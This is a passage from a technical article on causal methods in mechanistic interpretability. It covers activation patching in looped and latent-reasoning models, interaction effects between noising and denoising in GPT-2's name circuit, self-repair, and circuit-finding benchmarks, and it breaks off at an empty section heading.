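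The researchers then took a second prompt with the same ring and a different starting node. After a chosen pass, they copied the state from that prompt into the original run, at the position just before the answer and at the answer's first digit, and let the remaining passes run normally. On six-hop questions, two of the three trained copies of the model gave the second prompt's answer every time if the patch came after pass two or later. The third did so only if the patch came after pass six. An untrained model gave neither prompt's answer.

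The model relies on the state it passes along, but it is less clear what that state contains. If it held only the current node, copying it from a prompt with a different ring should make the model continue from that node around the original ring. This happened in only one of five trained copies. The amount of reasoning done in one pass can also vary, since a model with eight layers and only four passes made several hops in each.

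Recomputing the later passes was the only sensible choice because, in this architecture, the state reaches the output only through them. Holding them fixed would have prevented any patch made before the last pass from affecting the output.

Whether a patch persists also depends on whether the loop settles. Blayney and colleagues ran four looped language models for 128 passes on maths problems and measured how quickly each approached its final state. Three settled quickly, including Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025. The fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. In a settled model, each layer has its own resting value, so the state still changes from layer to layer but repeats the same cycle on every pass.

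Ha, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) report in *Beyond Depth Truncation* that Huginn shrinks small disturbances from pass to pass, while the four other configurations they tested amplify them. If each pass halved a disturbance, for example, less than 0.1% of the disturbance from a patch would remain after ten passes, even if the patched component were very important.

Huginn also receives the encoded prompt again at every pass. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), this repeated input, not the recurrent state, keeps a concept readable through all sixteen passes. So if a researcher patches the state once, the input restores the old value on the next pass. Changing the repeated input at every pass would be a better test. Sesodia and colleagues' models had no such input, which may partly explain why a single patch worked so well.

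A cruder experiment is to stop the loop early and see how much worse the model gets. Ha and colleagues show that this changes several things at once. In a 543-million-parameter maths model with two blocks, each normally applied four times, cutting the eight applications to one raised the prediction loss by 1.43 nats (a unit of log-probability). Repeating the first application eight times closed 47.9% of that gap. Letting the first block go through its four normal iterations widened the gap slightly, by 2.8% of its original size, and adding the second block closed the remaining 54.8%.

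The result is better evidence that the learned labels for the iteration number don't matter than that the extra iterations of the first block do nothing. The block has the same weights each time, so a "repeated" iteration seems to differ from a normal one mainly in its label.

Stopping early also gives the final layer a kind of input it never received in training. Ha and colleagues estimate that this accounts for 25.6% of the gap, a share that overlaps with the others because those already add up to the whole. The problem was absent in Huginn, which was trained with varying numbers of passes. Two models with the same architecture can therefore need different controls if they were trained differently.

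### Replacing a sentence of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (*Thought Anchors*, 2025) asked which sentences in that working matter. They used a 14-billion-parameter model and ten hard maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

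Their three causal measures differ mainly in what happens to the later text:

- *Delete it.* They stopped the model before and after a given sentence, made it answer at once, and compared the answers.
- *Regenerate it.* They had the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence, and 100 times from just before it. They then compared the final answers, keeping only those continuations from before it in which the model wrote something with a different meaning.
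- *Keep it.* They stopped all later tokens from attending to the sentence and measured how the model's predictions for the existing text changed.

Sentences that carry out calculations had the largest effect when the later text was deleted and the model had to answer immediately, while sentences that make plans or express doubt mattered more when the later text was regenerated. This makes sense because a calculation brings the model closer to an answer, but the model would often have done the same calculation anyway once it had a plan. In one problem, the model had to count the binary digits of a hexadecimal number and was on course to give the wrong answer, 20. Its thirteenth sentence introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first, which led to the right answer, 19. Regeneration showed a large jump in accuracy at that sentence. Forcing an immediate answer didn't show the jump,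 because the model hadn't done the conversion yet.

To compare keeping with regenerating, suppose a model answers a problem correctly 90% of the time, and a researcher replaces one sentence of its working.

| Sentence | Later text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | 0.90 |
| replaced | original, kept | 0.85 |
| replaced | regenerated | 0.50 |

The total effect of replacing the sentence is a 0.40 drop in accuracy, which is almost half of the model's original accuracy. Of this drop, 0.05 is direct, since it occurs even when the later text stays the same, and the other 0.35 passes through the later text. Anyone who ran only the experiment that keeps the later text the same would wrongly conclude that the sentence is unimportant.

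The researcher could also split the fall by keeping the original sentence and pasting in the text that the model wrote after the replacement. If accuracy were then 0.60, the later text would account for 0.30 of the fall and the sentence for 0.10. The difference of 0.05 between the two splits is an interaction effect, like the gap between noising and denoising. Changing a sentence is also unlikely to have much direct effect if the kept text after it already includes a line such as "so the answer is 19".

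"Direct" is also a loose term when the text is kept. Bogdan and colleagues describe their attention masking as isolating the direct effect of one sentence on another. Keeping the text fixed removes any effect that passes through changed words, but masking sentence 5 still changes the model's activations at sentences 6 to 19, and sentence 20 can attend to those. Masking also puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training, as they acknowledge. Its results correlated only weakly with those from regeneration (0.20 on average, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart). Some disagreement is expected because the two methods measure different effects.

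### Reasoning without words

Researchers can run the same experiments on vectors in latent-reasoning models. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) used short calculations that required an intermediate result. It paired prompts that had the same last input but different intermediate results, then replaced one prompt's activations with the other's at a single step. At the marker that opens the reasoning, this produced the other prompt's answer 90.1% of the time. The rate fell to 80.1% at the first latent step, 71.5% at the second and 0.5% at the fifth. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) removed vectors instead and found a similar pattern, with early ones mattering most.

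The swaps at the start show that the intermediate result usually decides the answer, so the 0.5% doesn't mean that the result is unimportant. By the fifth step, the model has probably already used it, and later positions can still attend to the earlier vectors. A researcher who tested only the fifth step would draw the wrong conclusion about the whole process.

Patching several steps can help, but it makes the result harder to interpret. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) used prompts that a small language model completed correctly only some of the time, and patched activations from correct runs into incorrect ones. Patching one step corrected 12.5% of runs and patching four corrected 33.3%, which Akarlar takes as evidence that escaping an error requires sustained intervention. Each condition had only 24 trials, so these percentages represent three runs and eight.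 Elsewhere the paper reports 29.2% and 33.3% for patching the same single step at the same layer. If 33.3% is right, the extra steps added nothing. Even a reliable increase would be ambiguous, because patching more steps also copies more of the correct answer into the run.

### What unrolling costs

All these experiments used ordinary interventions on an acyclic graph, so feedback mostly doesn't require different causal methods in networks whose loops take time. Researchers do need to ask a more specific question, stating which step they intervene on and how they treat later steps, and they usually need more computing.

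Unrolled graphs get large. A Sokoban level can last 120 moves, with three rounds of computation per move, so each of the 96 channels has up to 360 copies. Bogdan and colleagues' model has 48 layers and wrote about 4,200 tokens per solution, or roughly 200,000 copies of a layer. Testing every copy separately is rarely practical, and the results above show why testing one and generalising is risky. (Every copy of a component uses the same weights, so changing a weight changes all the copies at once.)

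Regenerating text also adds sampling noise. If the true accuracy is 0.50, an estimate from 100 continuations has a standard error of 0.05, which is as large as the whole direct effect in the invented example. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 2,500 continuations. Even at 100 continuations per sentence, an average solution in *Thought Anchors* needs about 14,400. Because each continuation uses fresh random draws, the result describes how a sentence changes the distribution of answers, not what the model would have written on that occasion.

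Some loops also include things that researchers can't rerun. Researchers can reset a Sokoban board and try another move. They can also unroll a chatbot's conversation with a person into a sequence of steps, but they need a model of that person to work out how the person would have replied to a different message.

### When the network is an equation

Unrolling fails in a more basic way for equilibrium networks. Besserve and Schölkopf (2021), in *Learning soft interventions in complex equilibrium systems*, describe a *deep equilibrium* layer as one whose output x\* satisfies

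x\* = f(x\*, θ)

where θ stands for the layer's parameters. Software finds x\* by improving a guess until the two sides match. These guesses do form a sequence, but they belong to the solver and not to the layer. Besserve and Schölkopf use a method that combines several earlier guesses to produce the next. A different solver would go through different guesses and reach the same output.

Activation patching can therefore give misleading results. If the equation has only one solution, a reliable solver will still reach the same x\* after a researcher overwrites part of one guess, so every component will appear to have no effect. To measure a component's effect, the researcher has to change the equation itself, for example by holding one coordinate at a fixed value every time the solver evaluates f.

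Equilibrium theory is useful here because it gives the effect of a small change without following the solver. For a single variable, differentiating the equation gives

dx\*/dθ = (∂f/∂θ) / (1 − ∂f/∂x)

In the loop between X and Y, 0.4 of any change in X came back after one round, so this gives 1/(1 − 0.4), or 1.67, as before.

Besserve and Schölkopf apply this method to models of an economy, where the "layer" is a set of industries that buy from one another. One of their examples is the rebound effect, in which more efficient production uses less energy but also lowers prices, which raises demand and can cancel some of the saving. They suggest taxing energy at the same time to keep prices up. The tax resembles holding the later text fixed, except that somebody would actually impose it.

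Their guarantee that a unique solution survives an intervention requires that 1 − ∂f/∂x isn't zero (or, with many variables, that the corresponding matrix is invertible). It is also local, so it covers only sufficiently small changes, and setting an activation to zero may be too large a change. The contraction condition from Saha and colleagues covers that case because it allows holding any variable at any value, but the trained network has to satisfy the condition. If nobody has checked whether it does, a researcher can run the solver from several starting points after the intervention. If the answers differ, the intervened network has no single output to measure, but matching answers don't prove that it has one.

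## Patching experiments within a single forward pass

Two correct patching experiments on the same component can disagree, even though an ordinary forward pass has no equilibrium to find or random text to regenerate, and each patch gives exactly one output. On the sentences about Mary and John, denoising ranks head 9.9 of GPT-2 small first among the 144 attention heads, while noising ranks it twelfth.

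### Four outputs for one component

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive what each experiment measures by comparing four outputs. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt, M the component, and Y the quantity of interest, such as the logit difference.

- Y(a) is the output of the clean run.
- Y(a, M(a′)) is the output of the clean run when M has its corrupted value (noising).
- Y(a′, M(a)) is the output of the corrupted run when M has its clean value (denoising).
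- Y(a′) is the output of the corrupted run.

Denoising measures the *pure indirect effect* (PIE) and noising measures the *natural indirect effect* (NIE):

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

The interaction effect (INT) is the gap between them, which can arise because the rest of the network is processing a different prompt in each case:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

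NIE = PIE + INT

In the invented example for head 9.6, the four outputs were 3.5, 2.0, −2.6 and −3.5. This gives a PIE of 0.9, an NIE of 1.5 and an INT of 0.6. The total effect of changing the prompt is 7.0. The remaining 5.5 is the *pure direct effect*, which is what changing the prompt does while the head keeps its corrupted value. (Papers differ in their terms. Pearl's original "natural indirect effect" is the quantity called PIE here, so it is safer to compare formulas than names.)

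This algebra works for any four numbers. In a transformer, INT is usually not zero because of the residual stream. A head adds its output to a sum that already contains everything the earlier layers wrote, and the other heads in its layer add to the same sum. Everything in the sum except the head's own output is the head's *bypass*, which reaches later layers without going through the head. An MLP layer has a bypass too, because the stream it reads also continues past it. Patching a component changes what it adds, but its bypass still carries information from the original prompt.

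Later layers receive the bypass and the component's output as one sum. If they only multiplied this sum by fixed numbers, the component's effect would be the same whatever the bypass carried. But attention, MLP layers and normalisation are nonlinear. Suppose, for example, that the final output is the square of the sum. The component's output goes from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the clean one, and the bypass goes from 0 to 3. The corrupted output is 0, the denoised output is 1, the noised output is 9 and the clean output is 16. The denoising effect is therefore 1 and the noising effect is 7, so INT is 6.

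Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in its bypass, and H̄ is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the output over the region between the four runs. In the example, the product is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. INT is therefore zero if the component has the same value on both prompts, if its bypass does, or if later layers only add the effects of the component and the bypass. It also tends to be small when the prompts are very similar.

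The researchers measured both effects for every head on five tasks and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For the name task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. It was 0.603 for a gender-bias task and 0.513 for Greater-Than, in which the model completes a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The correlation was sometimes much lower in larger models, at 0.15 for the name task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

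These correlations weight every head equally. If most heads have almost no effect on a task, a tiny interaction can change their ranking, so a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the important heads are misranked. In the name task, though, several important heads are misranked.

### AND, OR and addition

The toy AND and OR circuits are the extreme cases. Suppose a gate's inputs A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one.

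With an OR gate, noising A has an effect of 0 and denoising it has an effect of 1, so INT is 0 − 1 = −1. With an AND gate, the effects are reversed, so INT is +1.

| Gate | Noising A (NIE) | Denoising A (PIE) | INT | Noising A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) breaks circuits down into these three types of gate (it calls the last one an ADDER) and traces incomplete circuits to the OR gates. An algorithm that noises components one at a time and discards those with no effect will discard A, because B alone is enough. B then becomes essential, so the algorithm keeps it. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A instead. To fix this, the paper combines noising with denoising, which it says adds little computation.

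The last column of the table gives a second kind of interaction, the *cross-interaction*, which is how much A's noising effect changes once B is already noised. It equals the effect of noising both minus the sum of their separate effects. The separate effects sum to 0 for OR and 2 for AND, and noising both has an effect of 1 in each case, so the cross-interaction is +1 for OR and −1 for AND. Its signs here are the opposite of INT's, which makes the two easy to confuse.

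### The name circuit in full

According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. They assigned 26 of the 144 heads to seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | copy each name to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | detect a repeated name and pass on its earlier position |
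| Induction heads | 4 | do the same, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name movers | 3 | copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | copy names when the name movers are missing |

The researchers worked backwards from the logits using *path patching*, which changes what one head sends along a chosen path while holding the other heads at their original values. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 had the largest positive direct effects on the logits. All three attended strongly to the correct name, and in a separate test they copied whatever name they were given more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

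The researchers then knocked out all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the damaged network, other heads were now supplying the name. They selected the eight strongest that didn't already belong to another group, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Only four of these behaved much like name movers. The negative name movers had also become less harmful, and one of them, head 10.7, now supported the right answer.

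A circuit can therefore perform well and still leave out much of the mechanism. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the more complete 26-head circuit, which was 0.46 short. So Wang and colleagues also tested *completeness*, by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checking whether the two got worse by the same amount. For some sets of heads, the two differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the 26 heads are clearly not the whole explanation.

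The explanation did lead to one successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. On such passages, it preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. (The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.)

### What each direction misses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. These are their averages for six of the heads:

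| Head | Group | Denoising (PIE) | INT | Noising (NIE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Patching the clean output of head 9.9 (L9H9 in the paper) into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting the head in a clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294. Unlike in the invented example, noising head 9.6 *improves* the model's performance. Ranked by noising alone, head 9.6 would be 142nd of 144, below almost every head unrelated to the task.

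The induction head, head 5.5, shows the reverse. A name mover's clean output already contains "Mary", so it raises the score for "Mary" in almost any run. Head 5.5 passes on only the position of the repeated name. A corrupted prompt with three different names has no repeated name to avoid, so the head's output is useful only when the rest of the network is processing the clean sentence.

A researcher who kept the top 26 heads from either ranking would therefore get the circuit wrong. The top 26 under noising include all nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads, while the top 26 under denoising include only one of those nine, head 5.5. Denoising ranks the four backup heads that resemble name movers between 4th and 12th, but noising ranks them between 15th and 128th. The averages also hide a lot of variation across prompts, since the standard deviation of the PIE is larger than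 its average for 22 of the 26 heads.

A negative INT is not a reliable sign of backup, even though an OR gate has one. The four backup heads that resemble name movers all have a negative INT, so if it were reliable, they would all matter more once the name movers are gone. By the noising measure, three of the four don't, changing by at most 0.02. Head 10.2, whose INT is close to zero, rises from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 goes from −0.36 to +0.24, the largest change in the group, although its INT is just 0.002. The "backup" label seems to cover at least two kinds of head, and they can't be distinguished by INT.

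### Removing every head

Interactions between groups can be just as large. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 26 circuit heads with those from the corrupted prompts, the logit difference fell by an average of 4.75. It fell by an average of only 3.68 when they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, and it fell by less in 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

Replacing only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44. If the effects added up, replacing both groups of heads would lower it by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The interaction between the groups is −2.52, so the actual drop is 3.67 (3.68 from unrounded values). The heads outside the circuit therefore add 1.44 to the logit difference while the circuit is intact, but subtract about 1.08 once the circuit has been replaced.

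The original logit difference was about 3.56, so after a fall of 4.75 the damaged model gives the wrong name a higher logit on average. A fall of 3.68 leaves the average difference close to zero. There is no single answer to how much the other 118 heads help, because even the sign of their effect depends on whether the circuit is working.

Ablating two components together can also have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In the Greater-Than task, ablating the second MLP layer (MLP1, counting from zero) lowers the score by 0.374, and ablating the third lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other, so testing them separately understates their combined effect.

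### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Compensation therefore doesn't require dropout, although dropout might still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

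"The Hydra Effect" tested a language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each attention layer, it measured how much the layer's output added directly to the answer's logit, and how far that logit fell when the layer was ablated and later layers could respond. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, although it should have fallen by at least that much because the damage might spread. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused layer 20 to contribute more. Late MLP layers, which often lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. Around the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

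Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text in several model families. They found that self-repair was common but incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it overcorrected, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Some of this repair comes from LayerNorm rather than from backup components. Before computing the logits, the network uses LayerNorm to divide the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the divisor shrinks and everything that remains is scaled up. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which one head supplies 0.5. Removing the head leaves 14.5, and if the smaller divisor scales everything up by 2%, the logit becomes 14.79. It has fallen by 0.21 rather than 0.5, even though no other component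 changed its output. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect.

More of the repair comes from components that normally cancel part of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In the name task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of self-repair to the two negative name movers, which attend less to the name once the name movers stop copying it. The backup heads instead attend to it more.

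Rushing and Nanda suggest that backup may be a side effect of how a network normally divides up its work, rather than something it learned in order to survive damage that never occurs in normal use. Perhaps many heads can do the same job, and each does it only if no earlier head already has. They point out that the backup heads also move names in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. The idea doesn't cover every case, since previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have replacements.

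### Two rocks and one bottle

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that ablating one component at a time misses redundant causes. Philosophers call this kind of redundancy *overdetermination*, and their standard example is Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would break the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. The simplest form of overdetermination is an OR gate.

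In a related case, *preemption*, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, and Billy's would have broken it if hers hadn't. Mueller treats backup heads as preemption, and says that simple ablation would find the first cause but miss the second. But ablation finds the first cause only if the backup is incomplete. If Billy never misses, the bottle breaks even without Suzy's rock, so ablation misses both causes. Wang and colleagues found the name movers because path patching held the other heads fixed, so the backups could not respond.

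Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Causes in networks usually add up, at least in part, so each has a measurable effect. For example, the two MLP layers in the Greater-Than task overlap, but each has a clear effect alone. Still, some kinds of behaviour may be more redundant than others, in which case the components that patching misses won't be a random sample.

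Mueller recommends ablating components when they are active and also activating them when they are not, and counting a component as a cause if either intervention has an effect. This would find both inputs of an OR gate without testing any pairs, and it would find most of the backup heads. It would not reveal that head 11.2 can help the task, which only becomes visible when the name movers are knocked out. That head has an effect of about −0.36 in both directions, so it appears harmful in both tests.

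### Compensation without a loop

This resembles the heated room, where the controller hid the effect of an open window. Path patching stops the other heads from responding, much as clamping the heater stops the controller. But the controller keeps correcting until the error is gone, whereas nothing in a forward pass measures the final logits and sends a correction back. (McGrath and colleagues describe the response of the late MLP layers as negative feedback, but no signal returns to an earlier layer.) Later components respond once to whatever is in the residual stream, and nothing forces the response to be the right size, so it makes sense that self-repair often falls short and sometimes overshoots.

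By checking for loops, a researcher can therefore establish that a patch has one well-defined result, but not whether that result includes compensation. To find that out, the researcher has to compare the patch's effect when later components respond to it with its effect when they don't.

### Remove the interaction or report it?

Denoising keeps INT out of the measurement by design, but it misses the heads that detect repetition. Using more similar prompts shrinks INT, and with swapped names, the noising and denoising rankings nearly match. However, a sentence with swapped names still contains a repeated name, so patching changes little in the heads that detect the repetition. All four induction heads then fall out of the top 26 under noising, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names. Close agreement between noising and denoising may just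 mean that the prompts don't test part of the mechanism.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues think researchers should report INT as a finding, as epidemiologists do. They cite a study of stomach infections in which drinking alcohol raised the risk for younger people and lowered it for older ones. An average over both groups would have hidden this difference, the most useful result. In the name circuit, INT and PIE together separate most of the name movers from the heads that only work in context, and separate both groups from the negative name movers.

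That is a good reason to report INT, but INT is harder to interpret if you don't already know the circuit. For example, induction heads and negative name movers both have a positive INT, but they relate to the S-inhibition heads in opposite ways. Without the S-inhibition heads, an induction head contributes less, while a negative name mover does less harm. INT shows that a component's effect depends on the rest of the network, but doesn't show which part it depends on.

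Whether to include INT depends on the question. Someone who plans to delete a head from a working model wants the NIE, and subtracting INT would give them the wrong result. Someone who wants to know whether a head's output can supply the answer by itself wants the PIE. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect and perfect backup is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. Such a head is irrelevant to someone who plans to delete it, but important to someone who wants to know what its output can do by itself.

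Measuring both in GPT-2 small takes only 288 patched runs per pair of prompts, plus the clean and corrupted runs, compared with 10,296 runs to noise every pair of heads. Finding every head that *could* do the task is much harder, because some, like head 11.2, can be detected only when a whole group of heads is removed. Wang and colleagues knew which group to remove because they had already worked out what the name movers did.

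## Tests on networks with a known mechanism or none

Wang and colleagues had no correct answer to check their name circuit against, but some networks do allow such a check. Researchers can write the mechanism themselves, train a network so small that they can list every possible explanation of it, or randomise the weights so that nothing learned remains.

### Turning a program into weights

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer without training. The code is written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that acts on each position separately becomes an MLP layer, and one that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head.

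For example, a compiled program might report what fraction of the letters so far are "x". An MLP layer writes 1 at every "x" and 0 everywhere else. An attention head then attends equally to all positions so far and averages these values, so the output after "axbx" is 0.5. The compiler gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which keeps the 1s and 0s separate from the fraction. A good circuit-finding method should return only that MLP layer and that head.

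The ACDC algorithm removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues tested their algorithm on compiled models and reported that it fully recovered the circuit of a toy model. But compiled models are far simpler than trained ones. *Tracr* lists expressivity, efficiency and realism among their limitations, and says that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

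Gupta and colleagues released InterpBench in 2024 to make the test more realistic. Its networks are semi-synthetic, meaning that they learn their weights through training but must follow a given program. During training, swapping a component's activation between two inputs must change the output just as swapping the matching variable in the program would. If the component has no role in the program, swapping its activation must not change the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, and the researchers still know which components belong to the circuit.

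### Why compiled networks are easy

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction effect, the gap between noising and denoising, for each component in 129 compiled programs from the InterpBench repository. In 99 of the programs, this gap was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

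The separate dimensions explain this. An operation in a compiled network reads only the variables it needs, so whatever else is in the residual stream makes no difference to it. An interaction can arise only if an operation combines the patched variable with something else that differs between the two prompts. Suppose a program outputs 1 if a string has more x's than y's, and a researcher patches the component that counts the x's:

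| Run | x's | y's | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Clean, with the corrupted count of x's (noising) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with the clean count of x's (denoising) | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Noising has an effect of 1 and denoising has an effect of 0, so the interaction effect is 1, as with an AND gate. The program that averages marks has no such comparison, so noising and denoising have the same effect.

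This is a serious limitation for a benchmark, because if noising and denoising are interchangeable in those 99 programs, the programs can't be used to tell which is better. In GPT-2 small, the choice dramatically changed the ranking of heads in the name task. A compiled network also has no backup heads unless somebody programs them in. Failure on compiled networks is therefore a good reason to distrust a method, but success is little evidence of how it will handle redundancy or context in a trained model. InterpBench's trained networks may be a harder test, since the 99 programs are all compiled.

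The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, published in 2025, mostly uses ordinary language models. One track compares methods for finding circuits. The best were attribution methods, which use gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once, and methods that learn by optimisation which connections to keep. The other track compares methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable. A supervised method that learns a direction in activation space did best. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few active features. Their features did no better than single neurons.

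These rankings are more relevant to people who work on language models. But the correct circuit in an ordinary language model isn't known, so the benchmark has to score a circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. A high score doesn't show that the circuit is correct, because more than one circuit can reproduce the same behaviour.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations by looking for circuits first and then trying to interpret the neurons, and also by starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry it out.

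| What they searched for | What it had to do to pass | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | give each neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations | 45,543 |
| Places where either of two chosen algorithms could be | give matching results whenever activations are swapped between inputs | 159 |

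Both algorithms passed the swapping test, each in several places. The explanation is therefore *non-identifiable*, meaning that the tests don't single out one algorithm or location, and repeating them on more data won't help.

But the counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. In a second XOR network, for which the paper lists detailed results, one neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. To read the neuron as a logic gate, one has to choose a cut-off. A high cut-off makes it a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0), and a low one makes it a NAND gate (1 unless both inputs are 1). These count as rival interpretations, but both simplify the same fact, that the neuron's activation depends on how many inputs are 1. Allowing the neuron three values instead of two would remove the conflict.

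Some of the algorithms are also the same calculation written differently. Four of the 56 formulas for XOR passed the swapping test in this network, including these two:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

They use the same neurons with the labels reversed. A more substantial ambiguity, which relabelling doesn't resolve, is that either of two neurons can serve as "A or B", so each formula fits in two places.

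The problem was worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where algorithms could fit rose from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had only one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had only one place where an algorithm could fit. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

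Training one network to compute several gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the researchers added gates, up to about four. A language model is much larger than these networks but also performs far more tasks, so it's hard to say which effect would dominate. The largest network in the study distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. But those layers have only three neurons each, so this isn't much evidence about transformers. The study shows that more than one circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour perfectly, so a high score on a behavioural benchmark can't establish that a method found *the* circuit.

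### Ruling out candidates

A better choice of intervention can reduce the number of candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network that copies its input X into two neurons, A and B, which feed an OR gate. Either neuron is enough, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the behaviour. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves {A} and {B} tied, and no sensible preference could break the tie because the network is symmetric.

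If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit {B} leaves out A, so it predicts 0 and fails. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}. The paper proves that when some candidate is correct on every question, adding questions can never increase the number of perfect candidates.

We know which interventions to try in this example, but finding them is the difficult part in a large network. The algorithms in the XOR network were still tied after passing a demanding swapping test.

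*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* found a useful addition in its own toy network. The post treats a whole subcircuit as one component, and several subcircuits got perfect scores under both noising and denoising. The post then patches everything *outside* the subcircuit:

- *Completeness*: put clean values in the rest of the network during a corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the subcircuit has left out something that can produce it.
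- *Independence*: put corrupted values in the rest of the network during a clean run. If the behaviour disappears, the subcircuit depends on something outside it.

Subcircuit 34 scored highest on both. These tests can add information because the unpatched part of the network recomputes its values. When the rest of the network holds corrupted values, the subcircuit has to work with whatever it normally receives from outside, whereas patching the subcircuit itself overwrites the effects of those inputs.

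The experiment used only four inputs and one small network. But even in a large model, patching the complement takes only one more run in each direction for each prompt pair, so it seems well worth doing before anyone claims that a circuit is complete. If several circuits pass the tests, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them rather than picking one.

### Networks that have learned nothing

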